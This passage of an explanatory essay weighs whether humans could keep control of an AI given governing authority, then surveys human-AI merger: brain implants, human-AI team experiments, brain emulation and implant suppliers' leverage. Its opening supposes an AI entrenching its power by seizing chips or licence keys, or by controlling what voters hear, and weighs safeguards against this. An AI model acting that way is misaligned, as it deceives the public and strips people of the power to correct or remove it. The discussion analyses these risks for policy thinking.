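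If people gave an AI authority on conditions, they would need to keep some power that it could not take. For example, the AI could run on chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Its authority would then lapse unless people extended it, so it would need their cooperation to stay in power. People would also have to keep chip factories and armed forces out of its control, since an AI that controlled those could replace the chips or seize the licence keys.

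The AI could stay in power without breaking any rule if it controlled what voters knew. People who got all their news and advice from it might renew its authority every ten years without ever hearing a good argument against doing so. Voters would need independent sources of information, and enough human officials, judges and engineers to take over if they voted no. After fifty years of AI government, there might be few people left with the experience to do those jobs.

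A handover in stages would keep more of these options open. One region could let AI run its transport for five years while its neighbours kept human managers, and voters could compare the results before extending the experiment to courts or taxes. People who disliked AI government could move away, which would give the AI a reason for restraint like the one in Thompson's first case. Regions that people still governed would also train the officials and judges that AI-run regions would need if they wanted to govern themselves again.

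## Merging humans with AI

If an AI governed a country for fifty years, there might be no people left who could take over from it. Supporters of merger hope to avoid this dependence by making humans and AI parts of one agent, so that neither has to govern the other. Whether that could work depends on how the two are joined, and people use "merger" to mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of merger

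A brain-computer interface reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain to send signals back. Gradual replacement swaps parts of the brain for artificial parts that do the same work. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, without the patient noticing a change. Brain emulation copies the whole brain by scanning it in enough detail to run it as software. Institutional integration requires no change to the brain and occurs when people, organisations and AI systems depend on one another so heavily that neither side can leave.

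| Form | What joins people to AI | How a person could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer interface | Electrodes and software | Switch it off or have a surgeon remove it |
| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts that do the brain's work | Only while the original tissue still exists |
| Brain emulation | The person is software, like the AI | Not at all, if the scan destroys the brain |
| Institutional integration | Shared work, records and infrastructure | Manage without AI, if enough people still know how |

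Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* used the word even more loosely. It claimed that merging had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and search engines determine what they think. Merging might continue with electrodes in the brain, or people might "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Altman thought people would either merge successfully or become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He considered merger probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, while members of one team can care about each other.

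This is a good argument for shared goals, but it doesn't show that a closer connection would produce them. Friends can want different things, and a person who befriends a chatbot is still a separate agent. Some of the chatbot users that Sharma and colleagues studied were close to an AI and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Altman has since described a more conventional aim. In May he said that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", a statement that The Nation (2026) quotes and contrasts with the essay. People keep authority over the tools they use, so this aim is a form of subordination, with AI subordinate to humans.

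Elon Musk's case for merger rests on bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between a brain and a computer. He warned that people risk becoming useless as AI spreads because they communicate so slowly, "particularly output" (Fortune, 2017). A person can read a page in a minute or two but may need half an hour to type one. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain implants that would speed up this communication. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip* (Ma, 2024) reports that the company's long-term goal was still to improve the symbiosis of humans and AI by letting people communicate more at once. *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a political case for merger, arguing that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

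### Societies that merge with AI

In a more ambitious version of the argument, a whole society merges with AI. People in this hybrid organism supply goals and legitimacy, institutions allocate resources, and AI handles memory, planning and detecting patterns. Supporters claim that no other stable arrangement would let people keep their agency.

They reach this claim by elimination. Open conflict lasts only until one side wins. An AI that serves people, or that advises them from confinement, becomes more useful as its owners give it more freedom, so the owners who give the most outcompete the rest. Rule by AI might last, but people would have no leverage. That leaves partnership, which designers would have to sustain by making humans and AI depend on each other. No AI could move money or run a power station without cryptographic approval from several systems under human supervision. Models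 would need decades of personal data from particular people to work well, and their training would depend on feedback from humans, who could use it to veto changes. Competition among many AI systems would stop any one of them from becoming the organism's only brain.

Partnership faces the same competitive pressure that ruled out the other options. A bank that needs four approvals for every payment is slower than one that needs none, so competition rewards the bank that drops them. Designers who can make an AI depend on people can also make one that doesn't. A cell keeps its mitochondria, the usual precedent for partnership, only while it has no substitute for them. Supporters of partnership also reject rule by AI because people would lose their agency, but that objection is not evidence that such rule would collapse.

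Being unable to leave can also hurt one side much more than the other. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a bailout. Eight days later, their government accepted terms at least as harsh, because refusing would probably have meant a banking collapse and an exit from the euro. The creditors would have lost money too, but Greece would have lost more. Integration makes failing to agree worse for both sides, and the side that would lose more gets the worse deal. If a hospital can't treat anyone without its AI supplier, and the supplier has a thousand other customers, the hospital will accept almost any price.

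### What brain interfaces can do now

The most detailed evidence on brain interfaces comes from one man. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He is paralysed, and his speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

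He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He talked with his family, ran his computer and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. He judged 53% of his sentences exactly right at first and another 26% mostly right, and he corrected a further 13% himself. In tests with set sentences, accuracy was above 99% when he voiced the words at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50. A later decoder reached 99.2%.

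He also moved a cursor by imagining hand movements. Card and colleagues measured his cursor control at 2.9 bits per second, equivalent to choosing one of seven or eight equally likely options each second. Wires ran through his skull to computers on a cart, so carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment.

Brain implants can last for years. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, cites a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's wireless implant in January 2024. It was meant to let him move a cursor and play chess by thought. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by November 2026. That month, according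 to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Neuralink announced that American regulators had let it begin a pivotal trial, which produces the main evidence for approving a device. The implant is still experimental. Neuralink is also testing it for speech, and *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports on the third participant in the speech trial.

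Other companies want to avoid the kind of surgery Neuralink uses or to exceed Neuralink's bandwidth. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has promoted merger for decades, is advising Subsense, a start-up whose interface would use nanoparticles inhaled through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, reportedly raised $252 million in its first funding round (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*).

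These trials restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and so far only partly. A perfect speech implant would let a paralysed person talk to an AI as fast as anyone else can, which would help that person greatly but would not let anyone keep up with the AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that screens already put information into the brain quickly. To improve on screens, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what a person already believes and can do, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores any of that. Faster output would not speed up the thinking behind it, so someone who needs a week to decide whether to move abroad would still need a week.

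### When the human part becomes negligible

Even if engineers solve all these problems, the machine part of a hybrid could become far more capable than the human part. In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that this century's technology would produce machines with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He therefore thought merging with them was pointless, because the biological part would be so small that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine. Kurzweil once similarly estimated that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Musk has also said that human intelligence could eventually be less than 1% of the total.

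A calculation shows what this would mean for a merged being. Suppose it performs 10^21 operations per second, of which the human brain supplies 10^18, the higher of the two estimates that Restrepo used. The brain then adds 0.1%. If h is the brain's share of the work and d is the fraction of time the whole being loses by waiting for it, the being produces 1 − d with its human part and 1 − h without it. Keeping the brain pays only if

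d < h.

At 0.1%, the limit is 86 seconds of waiting a day. If the machine part grows a thousandfold, the limit falls to less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than a person's reaction time to a sound.

A merged being might keep its human part anyway, out of attachment or because the human part helps make the decision. Whether this can last depends on how much more slowly the being grows than rivals with no human part. If its growth factor is 10% lower each year, its size relative to theirs halves in about seven years. If the difference is 1%, halving takes 69 years, and if it is 0.1%, nearly 700. A human part that contributes almost nothing can therefore survive for a long time if it barely slows the being's growth, but this means it can't slow many decisions by taking part in them.

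AI also improves faster than brain implants do. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A horse with enough machinery in it might eventually match a racing car, but engineers would have racing cars long before then. Early discoveries about how brains store knowledge might help AI developers before they help patients. The companion still favours enhancing people, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but it also calls for a halt to AI research.

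### Do people improve a strong AI?

The calculation assumes that the human part does at least some useful work, but experiments suggest that people working with AI can make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On a scale like that of IQ tests, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the shortfall against the better of the two would be about 3.5 points.

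The average combines large gains and losses. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the accuracies were 55%, 73% and 69%, respectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

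It gets harder for people to help as AI improves. Suppose an AI answers 95 questions in 100 correctly. A person who reviews the answers fixes three of the five errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers, which leaves about 93 right. If a is the AI's accuracy, f the fraction of its errors that the person fixes and c the fraction of its correct answers that the person spoils, the person helps only if

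c/f < (1 − a)/a.

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who can change its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, they must be more than 999 times as likely.

Teams of people and newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results also measured the AI working alone, and in these the team fell further short of its better member than in the earlier analysis (g = −0.35). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative. However, the agents may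 have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The experiments also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Some of the harm comes from people trusting AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at reading breast scans fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI gave them wrong answers. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

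None of these experiments used brain implants, and a closer connection might help people sense when an AI is unsure. But an implant that only delivered the AI's answers faster would not make people any better at judging them. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though the studies cannot show that this division caused the improvement. If it did, that would be a reason for people and AI to stay separate and exchange results rather than merge.

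### Goals and legal standing

The human part of a merged being could supply the goals, which doesn't depend on processing speed, while the machine part did most of the thinking. Musk has compared AI to a third layer of the brain. The existing two layers already divide the work in a similar way. The limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, is much less intelligent than the cortex, but the cortex does a lot of work to satisfy those drives.

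This would take little time. The 86 seconds a day that the merged being could spend waiting add up to almost nine hours a year, enough for a person to reconsider some large aims. But a person who sets aims a few times a year and leaves the rest to a machine is giving it orders. That is subordination, even if an implant connects the two, and it has the same weaknesses, such as the difficulty of checking whether the machine did what the person meant. The merged being also differs from a brain, because the machine could record the person's goals and carry on without the person, whereas a cortex can't copy itself and leave the limbic system behind. The machine would need to keep consulting the person only if its own aims depended on how the person's goals might change.

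The law could give the human part another use. If only humans could own property or sign contracts, a merged being that dropped its human part would lose its legal standing. Suppose that loss would reduce its output by 5%. In the earlier example, keeping the human part would then be worthwhile if the being spent up to 73 minutes a day waiting for it, instead of 86 seconds.

A person can provide legal standing without taking part in anything. In the late 1990s, the roughly 600 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships. Many lent their names to businesses they knew almost nothing about. A merged being could likewise keep its human part only for legal standing. Legislators could demand real involvement, for example by requiring the human part to understand and approve every large transaction. That would add delays, and countries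 without such a rule would gain an advantage, as a state does when it breaks a containment treaty.

### Copied minds

Emulated people would have no slow biological part, so they could think as fast as their hardware allowed. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out what an economy of emulations, or ems, might look like. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they learn to build equally capable AI in other ways. The ems keep human minds and motives, but they can copy themselves as easily as people copy files.

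If emulated people ("ems") are cheap to copy, competition pushes their wages down to about the cost of running them. Suppose an emulated lawyer earns $40 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Each new copy earns $38 an hour more than it costs, so copies multiply until competition among them pushes the wage down to about $2. The wage would fall this far even if most lawyers refused to make copies at that rate, since one willing lawyer can supply a million copies. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, those whose copies are most productive and most willing to work under these conditions.

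He doesn't think ems would be miserable. An em on a subsistence wage can afford its hardware, electricity and cooling, and it need never be hungry or ill. Pleasant virtual surroundings cost very little. Biological people could no longer earn a living, but those who owned capital could grow rich in an economy that doubled every month or so.

Competition would also change what ems are like. If a version without a sense of smell or a capacity for boredom costs 10% less to run, wages fall to the cost of running that version, and complete minds can no longer earn enough to cover their own running costs. Nick Bostrom has speculated that this could continue until ems had handed most of their thinking to modules without consciousness, and no conscious being was left to benefit. Moravec also expected uploaded people to fall behind machines unless they turned themselves into something very unlike humans.

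Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is still a long way from a working copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that it is easier to learn how flight works and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. The opposing analogy is that a builder who knows no architecture can still copy a house. Progress so far fits Yudkowsky's analogy better.

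If AI comes first, ems would have trouble earning even a subsistence wage, because nobody would pay an em more than it costs to run an AI that does the same job. At $2 an hour for 10^15 operations per second, an em that needs 10^18 costs $2,000 an hour to run. If an AI could do the same job with 10^16, the em could earn at most $20 an hour and would have to cover the other $1,980 from its own capital. A person who became an em would therefore depend on what they own as much as any biological person.

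Emulation could still be useful for a time. A team of emulated scientists running at a hundred times normal speed could do a century of work on controlling AI in one year. The team would also have a century's lead over everyone else, so others would need very good reasons to trust it.

### Access and control

Musk has presented merger as a way to spread power. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his hope that Neuralink will bring "a sort of democratization of intelligence" and prevent a monopoly. Cheap implants alone would not achieve this, because a merged person's abilities would depend mostly on the machine part. Even if everyone received the same implant for free, someone who could spend $2,000 an hour on compute would get a thousand times as much as someone who could spend $2. If the richer person's investments then did better, the gap would grow.

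People might also have to merge with AI to keep their jobs. Once some accountants had implants that let them do twice the work, firms would have little reason to hire the others. People who didn't want brain surgery would have to accept it or find income other than wages. The implant would help them only briefly, since the advantage would disappear once everyone had one and firms could buy AI that does the work without an accountant.

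Whoever controls the machine part could have power over a merged person's decisions. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will interpret what users intend from "limited and noisy signals" and that OpenAI and Merge Labs will work together on AI models. When a signal is unclear, the software has to rely partly on prior estimates of what the person wants. Suppose a brain signal is twice as likely if the person means "no" as if the person means "yes", but the software's prior estimate is a 90% chance of "yes". The odds are then 9 to 2 in favour of "yes", so the software reports "yes". A company that could adjust those estimates could change what its users said or bought without doing anything to their brains.

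The man in Card and colleagues' study could see and fix the software's wrong guesses because the words appeared on a screen. One guess, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", was grammatical, but he rated it only "mostly correct". He could also turn on a privacy mode that stopped his data from being recorded. A faster interface that acted directly on thoughts would leave less time for checking, and the person might come to remember the software's guess as their own decision.

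A merged person also depends on the supplier staying in business. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. She came to feel that she and the device were one. The company that made it ran out of money in 2013, and surgeons removed the implant against her wishes, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. Someone who had relied on a machine for most of their memory and reasoning would lose far more than a warning system, and a supplier could demand nearly anything by threatening to disconnect them.

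Governments could give people a legal right to keep their implants and require every implant to work with AI from competing companies. People with their own computers could run the machine part at home, beyond a supplier's control. These measures would protect people from companies, but not from a machine part with goals of its own. A person can't easily check the reasoning of an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, and checking may be even harder when the AI's suggestions feel like the person's own ideas.
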